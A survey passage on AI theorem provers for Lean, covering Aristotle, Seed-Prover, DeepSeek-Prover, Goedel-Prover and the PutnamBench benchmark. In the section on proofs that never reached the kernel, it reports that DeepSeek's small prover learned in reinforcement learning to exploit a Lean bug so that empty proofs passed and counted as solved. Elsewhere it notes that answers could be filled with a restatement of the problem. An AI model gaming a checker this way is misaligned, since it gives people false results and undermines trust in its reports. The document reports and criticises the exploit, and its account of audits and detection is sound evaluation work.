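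The search in step 5 resembles AlphaProof's, but its network has over 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion. The network can reason in ordinary language before choosing a move, and can reason for longer when the goal seems to require it. A move may contain several tactics with comments between them. The comments remain visible at later steps, so the model can follow its earlier plan.

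The search can also try to prove the negation of any single goal, which lets it discard false lemmas. When Harmonic tested Aristotle on a Lean version of Tao's real analysis textbook, Aristotle found four false exercises. One was to prove that 3 is not an isolated point of the set consisting of the number 3 and the interval between 1 and 2. Aristotle refuted this by showing that no other point of the set lies within 1/2 of 3.

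If Aristotle fails to solve a problem in a round of attempts, Harmonic retrains the model on the searches from that round and tries again. AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem, whereas Aristotle trains on attempts at the problem itself and at lemmas from many proof plans, so what it learns from one plan can help it with another. Achim and colleagues report that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same search budget, but they do not say how many.

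Some of Aristotle's proofs are unusual. Problem 1 is about how many lines in a certain arrangement can avoid three given directions. People typically use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but tedious to state in Lean. Aristotle instead studied permutations that leave nothing in its original place. For one lemma in Problem 5, about a two-player game, it first found a proof using calculus and later replaced it with a more direct one using `nlinarith`, the inequality tactic that had also helped AlphaProof.

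Aristotle sends geometry problems to a separate solver built around Yuclid, which works outside Lean. Yuclid starts from a numerical drawing of the problem and lists the rules whose conditions and conclusions hold in that drawing. It then tries to establish them one by one, partly with algebra. For instance, it can use the fact that AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². This equation is linear in the squared lengths, so a computer can handle it quickly. Like AlphaGeometry, the full solver can also add points to the diagram.

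Harmonic built Aristotle for more than contests. During training it proved several theorems that Mathlib lacked, and in January 2026 it formalized AI-written proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

### Dividing Problem 3 into lemmas

Problem 3 concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that, for all a and b,

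f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a).

The problem calls these functions bonza, and asks for the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n. The answer is 4. The statement never mentions prime numbers, but early in its work Aristotle defined the set S of all primes p with f(p) > 1, which it went on to use in several lemmas. A proof built around that set can go like this:

| Lemma | Claim | Reason |
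|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(n) divides nⁿ, so f(p) is a power of p for every prime p. | Set a = b = n. |
| 2 | If p is in S, then f(b) − b is a multiple of p for every b. | Set a = p. Raising a number to the power p, or to a power of p, does not change its remainder on division by p. |
| 3 | If S is infinite, then f(n) = n for every n. | By Lemma 2, infinitely many primes divide f(n) − n, so it is 0. |
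| 4 | If S is finite, it contains no odd prime. | If p were an odd prime in S, then by Lemma 2 every prime outside S would leave remainder 1 on division by p. But infinitely many primes leave remainder 2. |
| 5 | If S contains no odd prime, then f(n) ≤ 4n. | If an odd prime p divided f(n), it would also divide pⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2. It also divides 3ⁿ − 1, and no power of 2 larger than 4n does. |
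| 6 | Some bonza function has f(4) = 16. | Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n. |

Lemmas 3 to 5 show that f(n) ≤ 4n in every case, and Lemma 6 rules out any smaller c. A Lean proof would split some rows further; Lemma 5, for example, contains at least three separate claims.

A prover can work on the rows in any order. Lemma 4 needs only the statement of Lemma 2, so the prover can put `sorry` under Lemma 2 and come back to it. If it gets stuck on Lemma 5, it can still work on the other five. Choosing the lemmas is the difficult part, and here most of the proof follows from the idea of looking at S.

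### How Seed-Prover works

Seed-Prover generates whole proofs, but it writes its lemmas separately, before the main theorem. Earlier generators usually placed intermediate claims inside the main proof. Lean can therefore check each of Seed-Prover's lemmas on its own, and the system stores the ones that pass for later attempts.

Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of proving each one. A single attempt has a 0.2⁵ chance of proving all five, or about one in 3,000. But if the system keeps every lemma it proves, it has a chance of over 99% of proving all five within 32 attempts.

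Seed-Prover also stores conjectures. A separate module proposes 10 to 50 properties at a time that might be true of the problem, without first working out a full solution. For a problem about an unknown function, it might propose that the function never takes the same value twice, or that it always increases. Aristotle's lemmas come from an attempted proof, so their usefulness depends on that proof's plan, while Seed-Prover's conjectures can help even when the model has no plan that works.

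The system has three levels of effort:

| Level | Method | 2025 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Makes 8–16 attempts and revises each up to 8–16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries. Takes one to two hours. | None reported |
| Medium | Also starts a separate light run for each hard lemma. | 5 |
| Heavy | Begins with about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. Takes days. | 3, 4 and, after the deadline, 1 |

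Revision saves many attempts. *Seed-Prover* reports that the second problem of the 2022 IMO took 8,192 attempts without it. With revision, the system solved the problem at the light level, which is equivalent to about 64 to 256 attempts.

At the heavy level, the store grows to several thousand proved facts. The system ranks them and passes a few hundred to a medium run on the main problem. It favors facts it rarely managed to prove, because the team found these were often crucial.

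On 155 past IMO problems, Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 in algebra, 42 of 55 in number theory and 7 of 14 in combinatorics. Combinatorics was AlphaProof's weakest subject too. The two systems were tested on different problems, so their overall scores are not directly comparable.

Seed-Geometry solved Problem 2, a geometry problem, in two seconds after people had translated it into the solver's own language. Like AlphaGeometry 2, Seed-Geometry pairs a rule-based engine with a language model, which the team trained on 230 million generated problems. The team also trained a second network to estimate how many steps remained, as AlphaProof does, but dropped it because its errors made long searches worse.

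### What Seed-Prover 1.5 changed

Five months later, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du et al., 2025) presented a new version that submits one lemma at a time to Lean. Between submissions it can search Mathlib or run Python experiments. An attempt may use up to 28 tool calls, and any lemma Lean accepts stays available for the rest of the attempt. During reinforcement learning, the success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10.

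The new version also starts from a prose proof, which one model writes and another turns into a Lean sketch. In the sketch, the main theorem follows from lemmas whose proofs are left as `sorry`. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system writes a prose proof of that lemma and breaks it into smaller lemmas in the same way.

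The sketch model earned a reward in training only if its sketch passed Lean, contained at least three lemmas and got a high enough score from a language model judge. Lean alone would not have been enough, because a sketch passes if its lemmas imply the theorem, even when one of them is false or just restates the theorem.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* reports solving 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems (87.9%), using about 10 H20-days of compute per problem (the H20 is an Nvidia AI chip). The first version solved about half, using 18 H20-days per problem. The new version also solved 80 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems and 33 of 100 problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Within nine hours, it solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition.

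The team ran the new version on the 2025 olympiad as well, and it again solved the first five problems:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 16.5 | 0.01 | 5 | 8 | 1 | Unsolved |

Even if the system had worked on all three problems of a 4.5-hour session at once, it would have finished only Problems 2 and 5 in time on that hardware, scoring 14 points. It was much faster than its predecessor but well behind the prose systems.

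### Comparison with AlphaProof

| System | What Lean receives each time | Source of the plan | Response when stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | One tactic | No written plan | Trains on variants of the problem |
| Aristotle | One or more tactics | Informal proof divided into lemmas | Revises the lemmas and retrains on its own attempts |
| Seed-Prover | A file with lemmas and the main proof | The model's own reasoning and stored conjectures | Revises the file and proves more conjectures |
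| Seed-Prover 1.5 | One lemma | Prose proof turned into a Lean sketch | Divides the unproved lemma further |

*Seed-Prover 1.5* argues that provers like AlphaProof call Lean too often and that whole-proof generators call it too rarely. As a compromise, its prover submits one lemma at a time to Lean.

The 2025 olympiad results are weak evidence for any particular step size, since Aristotle and the first Seed-Prover used step sizes near opposite ends of this range and solved the same problems. Achim and colleagues instead emphasize that both systems use natural-language reasoning to divide a problem into lemmas and train on feedback from Lean. That is a plausible explanation of their success, but neither team reports how many olympiad problems its system would have solved without lemmas. Both systems also used larger or newer language models than AlphaProof, which could explain part of the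 improvement.

### The problem that nobody's system solved

Problem 6 was to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. Students also found it hard, with 569 of 630 scoring zero and six solving it, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

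On the full grid, 2,112 tiles are enough. The obvious arrangement, which leaves the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048, with 2,024 strips above the diagonal and 2,024 below. That arrangement is the best on a 3 × 3 grid. On a 4 × 4 grid it takes six tiles, but five are enough if the uncovered squares in rows 1 to 4 are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3. One 2 × 2 tile then covers the middle, and four 1 × 2 tiles go around it. The 2,112-tile arrangement applies the same idea to the full grid.

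A solver must therefore give up a natural pattern, find a better one and prove that no other arrangement beats it. The proof can use a theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres. Going down the rows, one can pick out sequences of uncovered squares in which each square is further right than the last, and sequences in which each is further left. The theorem implies that the lengths of the longest sequence of each kind multiply to at least 2025, so they add up to at least 90. From this one can derive the minimum of 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112.

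The problem is also harder for a Lean prover because it requires an answer. If the language model proposes 4,048, the statement it gives the prover is false, and the prover can discover this only by finding a better tiling. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for Problem 6, and Wei said it "knew" that it had no correct solution. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to solve all six problems of an olympiad, as Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

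### Did a gold medal require formal checking?

Before the contest, there was good reason to think that formal provers might have an advantage over general language models. Language models had learned mathematics mainly from problems with short answers, and they were poor at rigorous proofs. Epoch AI noted that the best general models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USAMO, the American olympiad, whereas AlphaProof's proofs were rigorous by design.

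OpenAI and Google DeepMind then reached 35 points, a gold-medal score, without using a proof assistant during the contest. Formal proofs may still have played a part in training. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes OpenAI's method as general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, rather than formal verification. Google DeepMind trained its model on "theorem-proving data", but Luong and Lockhart do not say whether any of it was formal.

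Riehl reports that in a parallel test by the website MathArena, none of five publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, produced a completely correct solution. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then put these two models through a cycle of writing a proof, looking for errors and revising it. With either model, this method solved five problems. Both models had come out before the contest, so they could not have learned the solutions in training. Checking therefore mattered a great deal, but a language model could do it well enough in prose, even though it could make mistakes.

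To convince outsiders that the proofs were right, OpenAI needed three medalists to grade its model's work, and Google DeepMind needed the IMO's coordinators. Brown said that such proofs take experts hours to grade. For a Lean proof, people only have to read the formal statement. That is why, if Riehl could not verify an AI-written proof herself, she would trust it only if it were formal. This advantage grows with the length of the proof, so it is smaller for olympiad proofs, which are short.

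The contest was also a poor test of whether the prose or the formal systems can go further. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while Problem 6 was much harder than anything a system had solved. That left little of intermediate difficulty to separate the two approaches.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* asks whether formal proving is still worthwhile when proving in prose takes much less compute. It answers that Lean gives a model reliable feedback on as many attempts as it can make. The model's success rate rose during training, which shows that a prover can learn from this feedback, but the team did not train a comparable model on prose.

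## DeepSeek-Prover and other open models

Unlike Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its provers, the trained parameters needed to run them. Its family of Lean provers began in 2024, and anyone with enough hardware could download the models, test them and train new models on the proofs they produced. Within four months of DeepSeek's strongest release, a much smaller open model had outperformed it.

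### Synthetic proofs, feedback and search

The first DeepSeek-Prover, trained on a large set of synthetic theorems and proofs, generated whole proofs and solved 50.0% of the miniF2F test problems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) notes that these proofs often consisted of a few powerful automatic tactics that solved the goal by brute force. Such tactics hide the intermediate steps, so the model had little chance to learn how to plan a longer argument.

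DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with 7 billion parameters, came out in August 2024. The team built its training set of 9.6 million sequences by expert iteration, a loop in which the model writes proofs, Lean checks them, and the model trains on the correct ones. A general model with 236 billion parameters added plain-language comments at the start of each proof and between the tactics, so that V1.5 would learn to explain its plan as it wrote the Lean code.

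The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 theorems that it could already prove some of the time. For each theorem, the model wrote 32 proofs, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The training method, GRPO, compares the proofs in each group, in its simplest form by subtracting the group's average reward from each proof's reward. If 8 of the 32 proofs pass, the average is 0.25, so each correct proof scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the correct proofs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem, which is why the team chose theorems of middling difficulty.

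Reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 only slightly. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 50.4% of the miniF2F test before this stage and 51.6% after it. With more attempts it reached 60.2%, and a tree search raised that to 63.5%.

The search combines the two ways of building a prover. The model writes a whole proof, and if Lean finds an error, the program keeps the part before the error, adds Lean's description of the remaining goals, and has the model write a new ending. The search can also go back to an earlier point in the proof. Because most branches never reach a finished proof and so earn no reward, the search also rewards reaching new proof states.

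### How V2 divides a theorem into subgoals

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 followed in April 2025, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. It writes whole proofs and does without the tree search. Its main innovation is a way to get training examples from theorems that are too hard for the prover to solve in one piece. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe the steps:

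1. DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, works through the problem in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch, a chain of intermediate claims with `sorry` under each.
2. A program turns each claim into a separate theorem, which may assume the claims before it.
3. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove these smaller theorems.
4. If it proves them all, the program puts the proofs in place of the `sorry`s, which gives a complete proof of the original theorem.
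5. The program joins this proof to DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning to make one training example.

This division of work is sensible because general models could plan a proof but struggled to write a complete one in Lean, while the small prover needed little enough compute to run many times on each claim.

The first problem of the 1992 IMO shows how a theorem breaks down. It asks for all integers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The formal statement claims that the only solutions are (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15). One possible list of subgoals is:

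| | Subgoal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ≥ 2 | p is an integer greater than 1. |
| 2 | q ≥ 3 | q is greater than p. |
| 3 | r ≥ 4 | r is greater than q. |
| 4 | pqr − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1), where k is 1, 2 or 3 | k is less than pqr divided by (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1), which is at most 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 = 4. |
| 5 | k is not 1 | Otherwise pq + pr + qr would equal p + q + r, but it is larger. |
| 6 | If k = 2, the solution is (3, 5, 15) | p = 2 makes one side odd and the other even, and p ≥ 4 makes k less than 2. So p = 3, and the equation becomes (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11. |
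| 7 | If k = 3, the solution is (2, 4, 8) | p ≥ 3 makes k less than 3. So p = 2, and the equation becomes (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5. |

The small prover gets each subgoal with the earlier ones as premises. For instance, it can prove r ≥ 4 in one step if it is given q ≥ 3. Ren and colleagues also trained on versions without the earlier subgoals, where the prover has to work out the bounds on p and q itself. So one hard theorem yields a series of easier problems, some of which the prover can solve and learn from.

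The finished V2 model does both jobs in a single output, and Ren and colleagues print its proof of this theorem. The sketch was poor because it listed the three bounds and then the theorem itself as the fourth subgoal, which left all the difficulty there. But in the full proof, the model split that subgoal into cases for k, much as in the table.

The informal reasoning also contains mistakes. For k = 2 and p = 4, the model writes (2q − 3)(2r − 3) = 23, when the correct equation is (2q − 6)(2r − 6) = 22. This mistake doesn't affect the proof, because the Lean code uses neither equation and rules out every p ≥ 4 with an inequality. Lean checks only the code, so the explanation before a valid proof can be wrong.

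The proof is about nine pages long and repeatedly establishes facts such as p = 2. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Floris van Doorn joked about the repetition but was impressed. He wrote that proofs from some earlier models had felt as if the model had only learned to give `nlinarith` two useful hints.

The team needed only a few hundred of these joined examples to start training V2's reasoning mode. It then used reinforcement learning with the same reward of 1 or 0, generating 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems at a time. Early in training, the team also penalized proofs that left out lemmas from their own plans. The 7-billion-parameter version of V2 was trained on the large model's outputs.

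With 8,192 attempts per problem, the large model solved 217 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, or 88.9%. It solved 61.9% on the first attempt and 82.4% within 32 attempts. It solved ten of the 20 IMO problems in the test set.

When the model wrote out a plan, it scored higher in 32 attempts than the 78.3% it reached in 8,192 attempts without one. Outputs with a plan were about nine times as long, but the 32 attempts together contained only about a thirtieth as much text as the 8,192.

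### Proofs that never reached the kernel

The paper also reported that the small model unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model had not. The large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems, so the two together solved 62. Ren and colleagues attributed the 13 additional solutions to a technique the small model acquired during reinforcement learning.

The day after the release, a user in Jiang's thread pointed out that two of the small model's Putnam proofs, printed in the paper's appendix, seemed to prove nothing of substance. Both used a command that searches the library for a theorem that closes the goal. If the command finds none, it leaves a gap in the proof, as `sorry` does, and Lean should issue a warning.

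Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that in the old version of Lean DeepSeek used, combining this command with a certain kind of expression suppressed the warning and kept the theorem from ever reaching the kernel. DeepSeek had apparently relied on Lean's messages alone, so it treated the absence of a warning as a proof. The bug was in Lean's front end, which turns a user's text into proof terms, and newer versions had already fixed it. Listing the theorem's axioms would also have revealed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

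Nothing in the training discouraged the trick, since a false proof that passed the check earned the same reward as a real one. The PutnamBench scores were a warning sign because they broke the pattern in the rest of the paper, where larger models and written plans nearly always helped. The small model solved 23 problems without a plan but 11 with one, and the large model solved 16 without a plan.

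The fault affected the published counts in different ways:

| Original claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| 62 Putnam problems by both models together | A revised paper acknowledged that the small model had used the fault on several of them. |
| 49 Putnam problems by the large model | All 49 proofs passed an independent check, but the count fell to 47 because two formal statements were wrong. |
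| 88.9% on the miniF2F test | Unchanged. DeepSeek removed one faulty proof from the validation set, which does not count toward this score. |

The drop from 49 to 47 came from two misstated problems, not from the fault in Lean. George Tsoukalas, who verifies entries for PutnamBench, compared the formal statements with the original problems and found two that were much easier than they should have been. DeepSeek's model did not solve the corrected versions.

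### Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2

Kimina-Prover, an open model from the same month as V2, also reasons in ordinary language mixed with pieces of Lean code before it writes the final proof. Its developers built their training examples in the opposite order to V2's. According to Ren and colleagues, they started with complete formal proofs and informal versions of them, then had a general model reconstruct reasoning that could connect the two. This guarantees that the reasoning accompanies a correct proof, but it requires an existing proof, whereas V2's subgoal method can prove theorems that had none.

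A team led by Princeton University released Goedel-Prover-V2 a few months later, in versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. It too writes a long plan and then a whole proof. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) made three main changes to the usual training.

The first method generated problems of suitable difficulty. A language model wrote easier versions or parts of the problems the prover failed on, and harder versions of those it solved. The second method used failed Lean proofs. Even a failed proof may break the theorem into sensible subgoals, so a program extracted the unsolved ones as new problems. Some of these were false, so the team also included their negations.

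These problems were only useful if the translations into Lean were good. People had examined a sample of the problems in an earlier dataset that no prover could solve, and found that over 80% were wrongly formalized. Lin and colleagues trained a new translator, which succeeded on 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for Kimina's translator.

The second change was to train the model to correct its own proofs, given its earlier attempt and reasoning and the errors that Lean reported. For instance, if the model put the two halves in the wrong order when proving that P and Q implies Q and P, Lean would report a type mismatch, and the model could swap them. In a proof of several hundred lines, the error message shows which line to repair, and the rest can often stay. Half of the reinforcement learning examples were corrections and half were new proofs.

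Two rounds of correction raised the larger model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4% at 32 attempts, and its PutnamBench total from 43 to 57 problems. Scores fell considerably when the team asked for revisions without providing the error messages.

Correction also takes computing time, which makes the gain on miniF2F look smaller. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, a paper on a later model, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat 32 attempts with correction as using roughly as much computation as 64 without. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 89.8% with 64 uncorrected attempts, only 0.6 points less than with 32 corrected ones. The advantage grew when the model had up to five rounds of correction and more room for text. It then reached 92.7% with 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 attempts without correction.

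The third change addressed a side effect of training. The model's first attempts improved, but its attempts became more alike, so additional ones helped less. For example, a model that always solves the same half of the problems beats one with a 20% chance on every problem if each gets a single attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, the first model still solves 50%, while the second is expected to solve over 99%. Lin and colleagues therefore averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the model it had started from. This recovered some of the variety, and a moderate mixture gave the best scores at 32 attempts.

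| Model | Parameters | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, preview | 72 billion | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| Kimina-Prover, later version | 72 billion | 84.0% | Not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% |

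The table lists Goedel-Prover-V2's scores without self-correction. The later Kimina-Prover also reached 92.2% with test-time reinforcement learning, which AlphaProof used on its hardest problems.

### How 32 billion parameters overtook 671 billion

Goedel-Prover-V2 was 5.7 points ahead at 32 attempts even without self-correction, so self-correction was not the main reason for its lead. DeepSeek's large model needs far more memory, but the two models do a similar amount of computing per token. The DeepSeek model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 37 billion, while Goedel-Prover-V2 uses all 32 billion of its parameters.

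The smaller model also learned from the larger one. Lin and colleagues used both versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to generate the first set of training proofs, and the 671-billion-parameter version again to generate examples of corrected proofs. A student model can surpass its teacher in this setting because Lean filters out the teacher's failed proofs. The student trains only on the successes, which may have taken the teacher many attempts, and then continues with problems of its own.

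The newer starting model probably also helped. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained from Qwen3, a general model family from Alibaba that was newer than DeepSeek-V3. Lin and colleagues trained only Qwen3 models, so their results do not separate the effect of the starting model from that of the graded problems. The results do show that, once the best open prover's weights were public, a team could surpass it by training a much smaller model.

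### Open provers in 2026

Pythagoras-Prover, from June 2026, continued this chain. Leang and colleagues used Goedel's translator and its 32-billion-parameter prover to build a set of about 800,000 examples that Lean had checked. They trained their own 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models on the easy examples first and the hard ones last.

They then had a language model rewrite each statement in five ways, such as simplifying it, generalizing it or proposing a lemma. AlphaProof trained on similar variants of a single target problem, whereas this team produced variants for the whole collection in advance. Pythagoras-Prover wrote one proof for each variant. To save computing time, the team trained on these proofs without checking them in Lean. In a random sample of 2,000, 87.8% were correct.

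The larger model solved 93.0% of the miniF2F test and 93 of 672 PutnamBench problems. The smaller one scored 86.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, more than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model had scored. Leang and colleagues also trained an experimental version that starts with a rough proof and repeatedly refines the whole thing instead of writing from left to right. It was 2.58 times as fast but less accurate.

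These miniF2F scores may overstate what the provers can do on new problems. When the team altered the test problems in the same five ways, every prover it tested lost accuracy. One explanation is memorization, since the original problems have been public for years. But a generalized problem can also be harder than the original, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

Some open provers remained large. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) presents a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters that uses tools while it reasons. It reports the best results among open models as of March 2026 on several proving and translation tests. Its developers also added a step to detect illegitimate proofs, the kind of false success that DeepSeek had rewarded a year earlier. Academic groups were still building their own provers on a smaller scale. *NanoProof* (2026), an open prover designed for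 efficiency, came from a project with Czech university funding and time on a public supercomputer.

The company NEAR AI built a system on DeepSeek V4, one of DeepSeek's newer models. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists it among the systems that had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by September 2026.

### What outsiders could reproduce

Open weights let people check DeepSeek's claims quickly. Lean users ran the small model on their own machines within a day. They could also recheck the miniF2F proofs and find the faulty one, because DeepSeek had published them. *ProofGate* later ran an automated audit of 635 published miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. The Putnam proofs were harder to check because DeepSeek did not release them at first. It sent them to Tsoukalas, and the confirmed count came more than a month after the announcement.

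Outsiders could also test the models on problems their developers had not chosen. Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, used classical theorems instead of contest problems. They gave each prover 64 attempts, once with the theorem alone and once with the supporting results that a human proof had used:

| Model | Theorem alone | With supporting results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 5.3% | 26.3% |
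| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion | 5.3% | 7.0% |

This reverses the order of the DeepSeek and Goedel models on miniF2F. DeepSeek's subgoal training may be the reason, since it included many theorems with earlier results given as assumptions, but Pham and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their results suggest that contest scores are a poor guide to which prover would be most useful in a larger mathematical project. All three provers did badly on the theorems alone, even though they solved at least three quarters of miniF2F with half as many attempts.

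Other developers built larger systems around the open models. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) first uses Goedel-Prover-V2 to attempt a direct proof. If that fails, it looks up relevant theorems and divides the problem into smaller ones. This approach does not require training a new prover.

When a student asked in Jiang's thread how to repeat DeepSeek's training, other users replied that, as far as they knew, DeepSeek had not published its training code, and that computing power would be the main obstacle in any case. Lin and colleagues released their code and data along with their models, which makes Goedel-Prover-V2 easier to reproduce.

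### The distance to closed systems

On miniF2F, the open provers almost caught up with closed systems. AlphaProof solved 99.6% of the problems with its largest compute budget, and the open Pythagoras-Prover solved 93.0% with far less compute. The gap is much larger on PutnamBench, which is harder. In August 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 problems, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved 331. A year later, Pythagoras-Prover had solved 93, and several companies' systems had solved all 672.

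Those systems spend much more on each problem. Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover, for example, averaged about six hours and $74 per problem, and its typical proof contained around 18 lemmas. Pythagoras-Prover makes a limited number of independent attempts and does not revise them. NEAR AI's perfect score with a DeepSeek model suggests that the gap depends as much on the system around the model and the time allowed as on the model itself.

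## PutnamBench, from one problem solved to all of them

The gap between the open provers and the companies' systems was widest on PutnamBench. George Tsoukalas and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin released the benchmark in July 2024, partly because standard automatic solvers could already solve many miniF2F problems. None of the provers they tried in Lean solved more than one of its 640 problems. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover solved all 672 problems then in the set.

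### How the team wrote the problems

Two doctoral students and five undergraduates worked for several months to translate Putnam problems by hand for *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Each translation took about 25 minutes, and a second person then checked it for about ten. They wrote all 640 problems in the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle, and 412 of them in a third, Coq. Since then only the Lean set has grown, to the 672 problems listed on the project's website, UT Austin's *PutnamBench*.

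The team could include only a few geometry and probability problems, because the proof assistants' libraries had little support for them. Combinatorics is also rare, appearing in 26 of the original 640 problems, compared with 253 for algebra and 226 for analysis. Combinatorics was the weakest olympiad subject for both AlphaProof and Seed-Prover, so its scarcity probably makes PutnamBench somewhat easier for provers.

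The PutnamBench team published no formal proofs and, in its code repository, asks others not to write any, so that models cannot learn them in training. But this meant nobody had tested the formal statements by proving them, and a mistake in a statement is often found only when someone tries to prove it.

### Proving an answer and finding one

One of the easiest problems is B1 of the 1988 contest, the first problem of that year's second session. It asks for a proof that every composite number, meaning a product ab of two integers greater than 1, equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. The Lean version by Tsoukalas and colleagues consists of these parts, in order:

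| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,` | For every a and every b that are at least 2, |
| `∃ x y z : ℤ,` | there are three integers, called x, y and z, |
| `x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧` | all of them positive, |
| `a * b =` | for which the product of a and b equals |
| `x * y + x * z + y * z + 1` | the sum of their three pairwise products, plus one. |

The only idea needed is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. The right side is then (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1, which equals ab. OpenAI's GPT-4o used this substitution on its first attempt, and automatic tactics completed the proof. It solved none of the other Lean problems in ten attempts at each.

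About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. Problem B5 of 2008, for example, is to find all continuously differentiable functions f on the real numbers such that, for every rational number q, f(q) is rational with the same denominator as q. The answer is f(x) = x + n and f(x) = −x + n, where n is any integer. Older benchmarks such as miniF2F include the answer in the theorem, which can remove most of the difficulty. PutnamBench puts it in a separate definition that can be filled in or left blank. A prover given the answer has to show that these functions, and no others, have the property. Otherwise it has to find the answer first.

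The second task is hard to score automatically because Lean accepts any definition of the right type. A prover could fill in the blank with "the set of all functions that have this property", which would make the theorem trivially true. In *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, 2024), the release thread on the Lean community's chat server, Adam Topaz joked that a prover asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove in one line that it is correct. For yes-or-no questions, a checker can require the answer to be literally "True" or "False". Tsoukalas replied that for other questions it was unclear where to draw the line between an explicit answer and a restatement of the problem. His team's tests used the version with the answer filled in.

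### Two years of scores

The table gives the main Lean scores, dated by paper or leaderboard entry. The totals differ because the benchmark grew and some teams used older versions.

| Date | System | Solved | Attempts or cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 of 657 | 1,024 attempts |
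| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 18 H20-days |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 644 | 184 attempts, with corrections |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | Listed as 1,840 attempts |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | $23 on average |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 H20-days |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | $54 on average |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | $68 on average |
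| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | $74 on average |

AlphaProof is missing because Google DeepMind tested it on only part of the benchmark.

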